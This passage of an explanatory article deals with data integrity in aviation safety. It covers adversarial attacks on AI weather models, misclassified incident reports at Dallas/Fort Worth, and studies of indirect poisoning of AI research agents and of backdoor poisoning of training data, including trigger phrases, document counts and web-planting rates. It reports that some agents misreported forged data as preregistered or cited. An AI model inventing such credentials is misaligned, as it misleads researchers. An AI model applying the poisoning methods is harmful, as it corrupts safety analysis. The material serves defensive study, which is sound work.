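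Training a detector on examples of the attack can help. In the hurricane study, the original detector caught 30% of the altered inputs at its loosest setting, where it is expected to wrongly flag about 5% of clean grids. After the researchers trained it on which weather quantities their attack disturbed most, it caught 80% at the same setting. At a stricter setting, the rate rose from 10% to 70%, but at the strictest it stayed at zero.

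Those results come from ten storms, so each storm accounts for ten percentage points. The detector raised no false alarms on the ten clean inputs, but ten are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 5%. At four grids a day, that rate would mean 73 false alarms a year. The researchers also trained and tested the detector on the same type of attack. An attacker who knew about it could choose changes that avoid detection.

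### Other models and human forecasters

Weather services have begun to use AI forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. NOAA followed in December 2025 with three systems: a model based on GraphCast, an AI ensemble, and a hybrid that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. Both agencies kept their physics-based models running. The published attacks used historical data, and none interfered with a live forecast.

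Running several models from the same grid makes an attack harder if the models respond differently. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) compared how six AI models handle an input with strong random noise. Aurora and SFNO largely removed the noise and produced realistic weather, but the noise severely disturbed the forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS. The comparison does not rank the models by security, because strong random noise is very different from a small coordinated change, but it suggests that an altered input could make the models disagree.

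Good models often differ about a storm a week ahead, so disagreement between their forecasts does not prove an attack. A physics-based model is probably the most useful comparison for an AI forecast, because an attacker cannot calculate as easily how it will respond to altered observations, and changes that upset the physical balance between variables such as wind and pressure may fade as it runs. Two versions of GraphCast would be a poor choice because they may share the same weakness. Separate weather services are not fully independent checks either, because they use many of the same satellites.

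Human forecasters compare each AI forecast with the previous one and with satellite images, radar and ground reports, which the attack does not change. If a hurricane suddenly disappeared from the forecast but remained visible in the images, they would distrust the forecast. They would have less evidence of a problem if the attack hid a storm that had not formed yet. None of these experiments included forecasters, so how often they would notice an attack is unknown.

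Weather services make new forecasts several times a day from new observations, so a better forecast would soon replace a single false one. To hide Katrina until it was too late to evacuate, an attacker would also have to keep altering the data as the storm approached.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models until weather services can fully trust their data sources. That seems too strict for a service that still runs a physics-based model and has forecasters who compare its forecasts with the AI model's. The recommendation is more reasonable for automated systems that act on a single AI forecast, such as software that reroutes flights without anyone checking the weather.

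## Incident reports that are missing, altered or misclassified

Recorders and weather stations take measurements automatically, but an incident report exists only if somebody notices an event, decides to report it and writes it down. Other people, or software, then summarise and classify what that person wrote. An event can be left out or misdescribed at any of these steps, often unintentionally. At an air traffic control facility near Dallas, managers repeatedly misclassified events, and federal investigators concluded that they did so on purpose.

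Countries collect aviation incident reports in two ways. Under mandatory reporting, airlines, pilots, controllers and others must report the kinds of event listed in law. The EU's main law is Regulation 376/2014, and a separate regulation contains the list. Voluntary reporting covers anything else that somebody considers a hazard. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, says the purpose of voluntary reporting is to collect information about safety problems that other channels would miss. Mandatory reports should give a more complete count of the listed events, but they can still omit cases where the crew never noticed that another aircraft came too close.

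### How a report becomes a record

NASA runs the best-known voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), with funding from the FAA. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in December 1974 on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS opened in April 1976 and now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

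NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) processes incident reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and put it in a broad category. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record. They then choose some reports for full analysis. At this stage, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details. The analyst then assigns codes from a standard list and removes everything that could identify the people involved. After a final check, the record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

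The public record includes the reporter's narrative, so a later reader can notice a code that doesn't match it. But nobody can recover a detail that the analyst removed, or phone the reporter with another question.

Less than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data. NASA describes the database as holding the "most engaging, pertinent reports", which makes it useful to a safety department but a poor statistical sample. An unusual event is probably more likely to be included than a common one, such as a missed altitude.

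More people handle each European report, and Powel warned in 2025 that the account of events may change at each stage. Suppose a pilot writes that the controller cleared the flight to 4,000 feet, the crew read back 4,000, and the controller then complained that they had left 5,000. The airline's safety department shortens this to "altitude deviation after misunderstanding with air traffic control". The authority, working from the summary, codes it as an altitude deviation by the flight crew. Both steps are understandable, but the coded record omits the controller's possible mistake, so a search for controller errors will not find the event.

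### Software that learns from past codes

The number of reports in EASA's member states doubled in eight years, while the number of staff processing them did not. EASA therefore planned AI tools for 2025. One summarises a report and fills in mandatory fields such as the aircraft type. Another compares a follow-up report with the stored version and proposes changes. A third suggests a risk classification based on the kind of accident that could have resulted, how many people it might have killed and which safety barriers remained.

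Powel expects the software to be more consistent than people, which would remove some of the random differences between coders. But a model trained on past human codes also learns the coders' habits. If they tended to blame the crew when a narrative was unclear, the model will do so more consistently, making the error systematic.

Retraining on user feedback can correct such errors if users notice them. Suppose the software suggests the wrong code for 10 of 100 reports, and busy staff correct five of them. The other five enter the archive as codes approved by staff. Developers who test the software against the archive will then measure its accuracy as 95%, when it is really 90%, and retraining will reinforce the five remaining mistakes. To measure the real error rate, staff would have to code a random sample of reports without seeing the software's suggestions.

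Simpler automation carries a similar risk. EASA's new forms fill in the aircraft type automatically if an operator flies only one type. This saves time and prevents typing errors, but if the operator buys a second type and nobody updates the rule, every report about the new aircraft will list the old type.

Changes to a database can also look like changes in safety. In May 2026, NASA asked people who use automated scripts to process downloads from *ASRS Database Online* to contact it, because it was changing the underlying structure. After such a change, a script that looks for an event code in a particular column might find half as many events without producing an error message.

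### Why report counts are not event rates

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and on how many of them people report:

reports = events × share reported

If reports rise from 100 to 150, events may have risen by half, or people may have started to report 15% of them instead of 10%. The count alone is not enough to tell which happened. For example, Powel attributes part of EASA's doubling to Regulation 376/2014.

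ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 2020 drop came when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so it is very weak evidence about safety. NASA saw the high number in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. That is plausible, but the number could also have been high because more things were going wrong.

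A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. In the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests winter weather, holiday traffic and better safety as explanations, but adds that fewer people may have taken part. ACSF (2026) later concluded that its reports show where risk is concentrated but cannot be used to measure how much the risk has changed. It still considers the trends in its two largest categories meaningful because they contain hundreds of reports a year. But even with hundreds of reports, ACSF cannot tell from them whether people's willingness to report has gradually changed.

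The incentive to report also differs between events. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence for a violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. A pilot therefore has much more reason to report straying from the assigned altitude in view of a controller than briefly falling asleep in cruise when nobody else was awake to notice.

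The number of reports also varies by occupation. Of the 8,846 reports that ASRS received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and mechanics sent 260. Mechanics' 3% share of reports does not mean that maintenance causes only 3% of the problems.

The agencies behind ASRS acknowledge these limits. NASA does not verify the reports, so it could miss an invented one, including one written to mislead AI software. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. It advises against using ASRS to estimate distributions or trends in general, but recommends it for identifying hazards. A single credible report of a confusing runway sign is useful no matter how many other crews didn't report it.

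NASA once tried to measure real incident rates by surveying pilots directly. But Wood (2009) reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* that a review of the project advised against using its results to measure rates or trends. The National Academies give the example of a question that asked pilots how often they had landed while another aircraft was on the same runway or crossing it. The 240 pilots who reported any such landings counted 928, but about 20 of them accounted for 497. One pilot reported 100, another reported 80, and fourteen gave exactly ten, which suggests that many were guessing. Without those 20 or so pilots, the estimated rate would have been less than half as high.

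### Estimating the missing events from two sources

The overlap between two independent records of the same kind of event can be used to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose pilots report 40 cases in a year in which aircraft came too close, an automatic system detects 200, and 16 cases appear in both records. The pilots reported 16 of the 200 cases that the system detected, or 8%. If they were equally likely to report the cases that it missed, their 40 reports are 8% of all events. The total is therefore

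40 × 200 / 16 = 500

The two records together contain 40 + 200 − 16 = 224 different events, which leaves an estimated 276 that appear in neither.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of matches. It would be 571 with 14 matches and 444 with 18. Matching errors can therefore distort it. If an airline has removed flight numbers and dates from its reports, so that the analyst can find only 10 of the 16 matches, the estimate rises to 800.

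A different problem makes the estimate too low. A near-collision is more likely than a minor loss of distance to alarm the crew and to trigger the automatic system, so serious events appear in both records more often than they would if the records were independent. These extra matches make it look as though pilots report a large share of all events, when they report a large share of serious events and very few minor ones.

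The table shows an invented case with the same totals of 40, 200 and 16. This time the analyst has separated serious events from minor ones and applied the formula to each group.

| | Serious | Minor | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot reports | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Automatic detections | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| In both records | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Estimated events | 50 | 850 | 900 |

Estimating serious and minor events separately gives a total of 900, compared with 500 from the combined figures. Pilots reported 40% of the serious events but only about 2% of the minor ones, and 4.4% overall. Separating the groups helps only if analysts can judge severity the same way in both records. It also leaves few matches in each group, so one fewer match among the minor events would raise their estimate from 850 to 1,133.

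The estimate can be too high if the records cover different events. For instance, pilots might report mainly in remote areas where the automatic system has no radar coverage. There would then be few matches, even if pilots reported nearly everything in those areas.

Some claims about under-reporting don't include such a calculation. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, Simon Innocent, a senior director at Honeywell, cited EASA figures of 6,000 spoofing events in 2024 and said that the real number "is believed" to be 50 times higher. That would mean about 300,000 events, of which people reported 2%. The article doesn't explain where the factor of 50 comes from, and Honeywell develops equipment to counter spoofing. Heavy under-reporting is still likely, but automatic counts of lost GPS signals can't establish the true number because they miss some spoofed flights.

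Innocent also said that a quarter of the reported events happened during approach. Crews may report these events more readily because they are more alarming, so the true share could well be lower.

### The Dallas/Fort Worth case

In all these examples, reports go missing because people don't write them. At Dallas/Fort Worth, controllers and pilots did raise concerns, but managers decided what the official statistics would show.

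The facility, known as the DFW TRACON, guides aircraft as they approach and leave the area's airports. Its controllers normally have to keep aircraft at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. At the time, the FAA classified a loss of that separation as an operational error if a controller's mistake caused it, and as a pilot deviation if the pilot was responsible. If the aircraft kept the required distance, the event was a "non-event".

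Anne Whiteman, who worked at the facility, complained that managers were covering up operational errors. The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the FAA, investigated. The resulting report, *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005), found that for about seven years, supervisors had asked controllers whether they had kept the aircraft apart. If the controllers said yes, the supervisors closed the case without looking at the recorded radar data. A written order from 2000 prohibited supervisors from replaying the data until somebody had declared an error.

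The facility reported two operational errors from 1 January to 24 June 2004. On 25 June, during the investigation, the facility's new manager told supervisors to replay the data for every suspected error. They confirmed 36 errors by the end of the year, 28 of them of moderate severity. Investigators also checked 15 suspected errors from May and June that supervisors had dismissed, and found that five were real.

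The report says one supervisor recalled the former manager saying that his performance ratings depended on the number of errors and staff grievances, and that replaying the data would anger the controllers' union. The manager also did not want to pay overtime for quality reviews. He denied starting the practice, but investigators found his statements contradictory. Whiteman had suspected that a scheme giving controllers four hours off after 90 days without an error contributed to the practice. The investigators did not consider it an important cause, because it lasted only a year and led to only one award.

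The FAA promised to watch the facility closely. Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers now investigated suspected errors but misclassified them. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they wrongly recorded 39 events as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Of these 62 events, 52 were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. In the other 10, an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without coordination.

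The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. One method managers often used was to ignore the sensor the controller had been using and take the distance from another that showed enough separation. For example, if one sensor measures 850 feet of vertical separation between two aircraft and another measures 1,050 feet, choosing the second measurement hides the error. Both values are genuine radar measurements, so a check for altered data would find nothing wrong.

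### Evidence of intent and the checks that failed

From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations reported at Dallas (25%) were really operational errors. At other TRACONs, 14 of 533 (about 3%) were. If Dallas had had the same rate as the others, the chance of finding 8 or more in 32 would have been less than one in 500,000.

That rules out bad luck but not incompetence. The stronger evidence of intent is that the errors were obvious to experts, the seven managers involved were experienced, and FAA safety staff had pointed out the errors to some of them. Two managers said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The DOT Office of Inspector General called the evidence of intent compelling and said the only alternative was negligence or incompetence.

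Investigators found a culture of protecting controllers from blame but could not establish a specific motive. They found no order from FAA leaders, and they ruled out performance pay because it depended on national targets that a single facility could hardly affect. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that had forwarded the complaints, went somewhat further and said that the managers wanted to record fewer controller errors.

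In the 18 months to July 2007, 37 of the 129 losses of separation that the facility recorded as pilot deviations (29%) were misclassified. A model trained on these records would have learned to attribute controllers' mistakes to pilots. If the managers misclassified the events on purpose, this was data poisoning, even though nobody seems to have had a machine-learning model in mind.

Several checks should have caught this. The FAA's safety office had promised two years of unannounced visits but made the last one in June 2005. After that it sampled radar data remotely and asked the facility to assess itself, and the facility reported 100% compliance. In March 2007, FAA evaluators called the process for reviewing incidents "commendable", according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009). In August, the facility won a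 regional award based partly on its number of errors.

FAA inspectors were also supposed to verify pilot deviations independently, but often passed them on unchecked if the airline took part in a voluntary reporting programme for pilots. If the programme's panel then decided that the pilot was not at fault, it dropped the matter and nobody told the TRACON to reconsider the controller's role. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction because of the false classification.

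The FAA removed the manager and assistant manager and agreed to install automatic detection at Dallas sooner, according to AIN's *Washington Report* (2008). It also planned to let controllers report their own mistakes without penalty, according to The Washington Times (2008). The inspector general also recommended that an office outside the air traffic organisation carry out unannounced audits, and that quality staff no longer report to the managers whose results they checked. In January 2012, the FAA moved investigations from individual facilities to three regional offices.

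The 2009 audit looked for the same problem elsewhere and found only three misclassified events among the 372 it examined at 13 facilities, so Dallas was probably exceptional. But auditors could examine only events that somebody had recorded or that an automatic system had detected, and TRACONs had no such system in regular use. The audit therefore does not show how many events were missing.

### What happened when detection became automatic

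A comparison of FAA air traffic facilities suggested that many errors went unreported where detection was not automatic. In 2003, only 20 of the 524 facilities detected errors automatically. All 20 were en route centres, which control aircraft at higher altitudes. They handled about a quarter of the traffic but reported 684 errors, compared with 501 at all the other facilities, or about four times as many per flight. The centres' rules require more distance between aircraft, which may explain part of the difference. But outsiders such as pilots brought to light 22% of the errors at the other facilities, compared with 4% at the centres.

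The FAA then introduced an automatic detection system for TRACONs and towers, and a voluntary reporting programme for controllers. Recorded operational errors rose 53% nationally, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. At Dallas they rose from 84 to 143. The FAA attributed this mostly to better reporting.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disagreed in part, because errors had also risen at the en route centres, where automatic detection was nothing new. Southern California's TRACON added 147 errors because the FAA withdrew a waiver that had allowed aircraft to land closer together. Separating these two groups from the rest gives the following picture:

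| | 2009 | 2010 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route centres | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| Landings under the withdrawn waiver | 0 | 147 | – |
| All other errors | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |

Excluding the reclassified landings, errors rose only slightly faster outside the centres than inside them. If the real number of errors grew at the same rate in both places, better detection explains very little of the national increase. That assumption may be wrong, and part of the rise at the centres may have come from the FAA becoming stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's wrong readback. Still, the centres are the best available comparison, and they don't support the FAA's explanation.

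Better data can make a safe system look worse, which creates pressure to explain the numbers away. In 2011, the national total barely changed, at 1,895, but it excluded 157 take-offs and landings made at Charlotte while a disabled aircraft was partly inside the runway's protected area. Staff had first classified these as runway incursions, but the FAA reclassified them as non-events after senior officials judged that safety was not at risk. Unlike the events at Dallas, this was an open disagreement about a definition, but it had a similar effect on the count.

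Automatic detection also left some incidents uninvestigated. By 2013, FAA staff investigated an alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance, so they would not investigate two aircraft 2.2 miles apart under a three-mile rule. The regional offices had 16 investigators and expected another 600 to 900 reports a day once they reviewed all the alerts, or about 40 to 55 per investigator.

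About half of the event reports in the controllers' voluntary programme had no counterpart in the FAA's official database. The inspector general wanted the FAA to add any losses of separation among them to the official count. The FAA cited legal and technical problems and said automatic detection already captured the vast majority of losses, but it had not matched the two sources to check. Matching them would have given it the three numbers it needed to estimate the total, which are the number of events in each source and the number in both.

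### Confidentiality and wider use of the data

The details that analysts need to match two sources can also identify the people involved, which gives pilots and controllers good reason to worry. When the FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, it promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, but many in aviation did not trust an agency that could also punish them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, this is why the FAA asked NASA to run the system. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if they can stay anonymous and will not face disciplinary or legal consequences.

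Pilots' associations now apply the same argument to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European and international pilots' federations (ECA and IFALPA) point out that pilots agreed to flight data monitoring on the condition that airlines use the data only for safety and keep it confidential. They want the data to stay within the monitoring programme unless pilots collectively give specific consent. They also want legal protection against its use in criminal or disciplinary cases, and compensation if a company profits from systems that depend on it.

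The safety argument for keeping pilots' reports out of disciplinary files is stronger than the argument for compensation for the data. A pilot who expects a report to be used for discipline may not file the next one, and a model cannot learn from a report that was never filed. The loss would be hard to notice, because a drop in reports can look like an improvement in safety. Compensation concerns who should benefit from the data, and would not by itself make the data more accurate or complete.

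There is also a strong case for using incident reports more widely. The warning that might have saved TWA Flight 514 stayed inside one airline. Investigators at Dallas needed voice and radar recordings to show that official classifications were false, but they were too late to check one suspected error because the FAA had deleted the radar data after 45 days, as its rules required. In their 2009 audit, they could not tell whether a controller had contributed to four pilot deviations because the radar data no longer existed. Confidentiality that prevents anyone from comparing a report with other evidence protects honest reporters, but it can also protect a manager who alters their reports.

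Analysts often need less personal information than they ask for. The two-source estimate, for example, needs only three totals, without names. An independent body that both sides trust could match pilots' reports with automatic detections and publish only those totals. NASA does something similar when it combines several reports of the same event before removing identifying details. Totals would not be enough for a model that must be trained on complete flights, and the records of those flights may identify the crew even without names if they include a rare event at a small airport.

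The EU's Regulation 376/2014 covers report quality and the protection of people involved in reported incidents. Except where national criminal law applies, states may not start proceedings over unintentional violations they learned of only through a report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious and obvious disregard of risk that amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility. National databases may not contain personal details such as names.

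The regulation sets minimum contents for each report and a common method for classifying risk. It also requires organisations, states and EASA to check their data, particularly whether the stored report matches the information first collected. That is the right check for the changes Powel warns about, whether a person or an AI tool makes them. It works best at the airline, where somebody can still ask the reporter what happened.

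The managers who handled the reports at Dallas made the false entries, so protecting reporters would not have prevented the misclassification. A consistency check might have exposed it, but only if someone outside the facility had compared the managers' conclusions with the original radar and voice recordings before the FAA deleted them.

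## False records planted for AI analysts to find

The Dallas managers could falsify records because they worked inside the facility. An outsider cannot easily edit an airline's or regulator's database, but may be able to mislead an AI system that looks for evidence elsewhere. In indirect poisoning, the attacker places false records where such a system is likely to find them, without tampering with the model, its training data or the computer it runs on. The system downloads the records, analyses them competently and reports a false result.

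Planting false records works only if the AI system chooses its own sources. Such systems, called agents, are language models with tools for searching the web, downloading files and running calculations. If a researcher asks about go-around rates at an airport, an agent may look for position logs and weather records on public sites where scientists share data. Almost anyone can upload a dataset to these sites, including an altered copy of a genuine one.

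Indirect poisoning counts as data poisoning because the agent, working as an analyst, draws conclusions from false records. The model doesn't change, so deleting the false dataset protects later analyses, but it doesn't correct reports already published.

### A forged comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested indirect poisoning on five research topics: whether autonomous vehicles in California are safer than human drivers, hiring discrimination, fertility and immigration in Europe, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation.

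The genuine data on vehicle safety came from two sources. California publishes the reports that companies must file on collisions involving their autonomous vehicles, including minor ones. The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), a federal database, covers only fatal crashes. Raw counts make autonomous vehicles look safer, but the two sources count different kinds of crash, and neither gives the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A careful analyst would say that these data cannot establish whether autonomous vehicles are safer.

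One of the researchers played the attacker and made the sources look comparable by inventing annual mileage figures and changing the severity labels in the FARS data so that it seemed to include minor crashes. The researcher also added fake fatal crashes to the California data and wrote misleading documentation. One version of the forged dataset made autonomous vehicles look more dangerous than human drivers, and another exaggerated the vehicles' safety.

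False mileage alone can determine the result of such a comparison. Suppose a fleet has 60 crashes in 20 million miles, or 3 per million miles. A forger could raise the rate to 6 by halving the mileage, or lower it to 1.5 by doubling the mileage. The crash reports would all still be genuine, so checking them against California's originals would not expose the forgery. The changed severity labels should have been easier to catch, because a database of fatal crashes cannot contain minor ones.

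### What the agents concluded

The researchers tested three widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). They uploaded each forged dataset to one of four data-sharing sites. To avoid spreading false information, they kept the uploads private and altered the sites' replies so that the datasets looked public to the agents.

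A second researcher independently wrote three sets of instructions for each topic, none of which mentioned a dataset. The vaguest was a single sentence asking for research on the topic. A more specific set added some direction, such as asking for an explanation of how different reporting rules complicate the comparison in the vehicle topic. The most detailed set asked for a critical study of such problems. With two versions of the forged data per topic and five repetitions, there were 450 runs.

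The agents downloaded the forged data in 379 runs (84%). In 223 runs (50%), the agent's work included false results without any caveat, and in another 44 (10%) it included them with a caveat or a partial detection. The attack succeeded about equally often in either direction, so an attacker could apparently choose which false answer to promote.

False results appeared without a caveat in 32 of 90 runs (36%) on the vehicle topic, the lowest share of the five topics. The instructions for that topic were more specific and included a warning that the sources were hard to compare, which may have made the agents more cautious. The highest share was 62 of 90 (69%), for AI and motivation, a topic with little established research. Among the agents, Codex had the lowest rate, at 31%, compared with 55% for Claude and 62% for Gemini.

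The 50% figure includes runs in which the false data affected the statistics but not necessarily the conclusion. The table shows how often the agents reached a false conclusion under the vaguest and the most detailed instructions, with 150 runs of each.

| | One-sentence instructions | Detailed, critical instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded the forged data | 136 | 115 |
| Reached a false conclusion | 92 | 40 |
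| Detected a problem, fully or partly | 5 | 9 |

Agents given the critical instructions reached 52 fewer false conclusions than those given the vaguest ones. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to agents that never downloaded the forged data, often because their search terms were too broad or too narrow, but their figures suggest that what agents did after downloading it mattered more. With the vaguest instructions, 68% of the runs that downloaded the data ended in a false conclusion. At that rate, the 115 downloads under the critical instructions would have led to about 78 false conclusions, but there were only 40. Fewer downloads therefore account for about 14 of the 52 false conclusions avoided, and what agents did after downloading accounts for the other 38.

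Agents sometimes dropped the forged data because it had not gone through peer review. More often, they dropped it because they judged it too weak statistically or unsuitable for the methods in their instructions. These reasons are sensible, but a forger could get around them by making a larger dataset that suited those methods.

### How often the agents noticed

The study classifies a detection as full if the agent recognised deliberate manipulation, and as partial if it noticed that something was wrong but blamed an honest error, such as a flawed method or a reporting mistake.

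| Detection | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 0.9% |
| Partial | 23 | 5.1% |
| None | 423 | 94.0% |

In 352 runs, the agent had the forged data but missed the manipulation. In another 71 runs without detection, it had never downloaded the data. Codex detected a problem in 17 of its 150 runs, Claude in 7 and Gemini in 3. The critical instructions did not reliably improve detection.

Noticing a flaw in forged data may be enough to keep a false figure out of a report, even if the analyst doesn't recognize the forgery. For example, some agents noticed that the forged fertility data could not support the causal claims in its documentation, but treated this as the common mistake of confusing correlation with causation. An analyst who assumes an honest mistake has little reason to distrust the rest of the file or other files from the same source.

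Some agents even made the forgery look more credible. One falsely described the forged dataset as preregistered, meaning that its creators had published their research plan in advance. Another said that a peer-reviewed paper cited the forged dataset, when the paper cited only the original. Agents that found both versions sometimes criticised the genuine one, repeating invented flaws from the forger's documentation. Finding the original data therefore does not always expose the forgery.

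The experiment probably gives a better idea of how agents treat forged data than of how often they would find it on the open web. The agents had instructions to use the researchers' own search tool first. In spot checks without that instruction, they still looked for datasets, but this doesn't show they would have found the forged ones. All five topics were social questions on which experts disagree. An agent may be harder to mislead about aircraft performance, where physics rules out many false values, though forged crash or incident counts could be just as plausible as the forged data in the experiment.

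### Two safeguards and their costs

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 tests with the one-sentence instructions, 150 of them without a safeguard. In the next 150, they told the agents to act as honest, rigorous and critical scientists. In the last 150, they kept this persona and also had the agents audit every dataset.

The audit consisted of five checks. The agent looked for credible papers that used the dataset, examined signs of popularity such as downloads, searched for statistical anomalies, compared the data with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have manipulated it. The table gives the results as a share of runs. In the last row, a forgery counts as detected if at least one of the three agents noticed it.

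| | No safeguard | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the forged data | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| Produced false results, with or without a caveat | 77% | 55% | 9% |
| Detected a problem, fully or partly | 8% | 31% | 77% |
| At least one of three agents detected a problem | 20% | 72% | 96% |

With the persona alone, false results still appeared without any caveat in 25 of 150 runs. With the audit, this happened in none of 150 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The audit also changed how the agents explained the problem. Full detections rose from 14% with the persona to 59% with the audit, while partial detections stayed below 20%.

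The audit had a measured false alarm rate of 2%. It advised against using three genuine datasets because they contained real statistical anomalies. That rate becomes a burden if forgeries are rare. If one in 1,000 datasets were forged, auditing all 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms and at most one real detection.

The study does not report how much time or computing the audit required. Running five checks on every dataset must add some of both, and running three agents roughly triples the work. The extra work is probably justified for a study that will influence safety rules, but it may not be for a quick question about yesterday's flights.

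A poor match with related datasets was the strongest predictor that an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. This shows how the agents weighed their own checks, not which check best identifies forgeries. But it fits the temperature spike at Charles de Gaulle, where neighbouring stations gave the clearest evidence. Popularity is a weaker sign, because three of the four sites count an uploader's own downloads. The researchers didn't test the audit against an attacker who knew about it and tried to pass all five checks.

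### False examples in training data

An attacker can also try to influence what a model learns. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, mostly from the public web, so anything published there may become training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) investigated how many false documents an attacker would need. The paper was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

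The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 false documents into each model's training text. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Larger models train on more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

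The implanted behaviour made the model respond with gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Anthropic cautions that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The result seems to conflict with the contamination model, in which the effect of false records depends on their share of the data. The trigger phrase probably explains the difference. Ordinary text doesn't contain it, so the clean documents include no examples of the correct response to it. Among the documents that do contain the phrase, the false share is

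250 / (250 + 0) = 100%

whether the whole collection has a million documents or a billion. If 4,750 genuine documents also contained the phrase, the false share would drop to 5%, and the model would see the normal response far more often than gibberish.

A safety department is more likely to fine-tune a finished model on its own reports than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that success in poisoning a model during fine-tuning also depended mainly on the number of false examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. None of the experiments used incident reports, but in principle somebody could plant reports that combine an unusual phrase with a low risk rating. A model trained on them might underrate the risk only in reports containing that phrase, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem.

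Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar implanted behaviour. They did not test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether clean later training would remove a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent runs a command chosen by the attacker. The behaviour survived, but a strong effect required far more false text. When 0.1% of the training text was false, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts that contained an ordinary-looking trigger. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was about 10%.

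In the smallest test, the team used 2,500 false documents and the rare string, and the command ran on only 1.4% of prompts. That result is uncertain because it comes from a single trained model, but it suggests that 250 documents are not enough for every kind of attack.

The false documents also have to get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page would end up there. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large web archive. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. The overall chance is therefore

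0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 750. To get 250 false documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

They also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, using three pairs of companies that included Boeing and Airbus. The comments shifted the models' preferences, but later clean training removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the larger ones kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, implanted behaviour was stronger in larger models. The two studies planted different things, a general preference and a response to a trigger, so neither supports a simple rule about model size.

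Many developers have AI rewrite training text before they use it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. A believable false claim about an aircraft's safety record may therefore be more likely to survive rewriting than obvious nonsense.

### Instructions inside logs and reports

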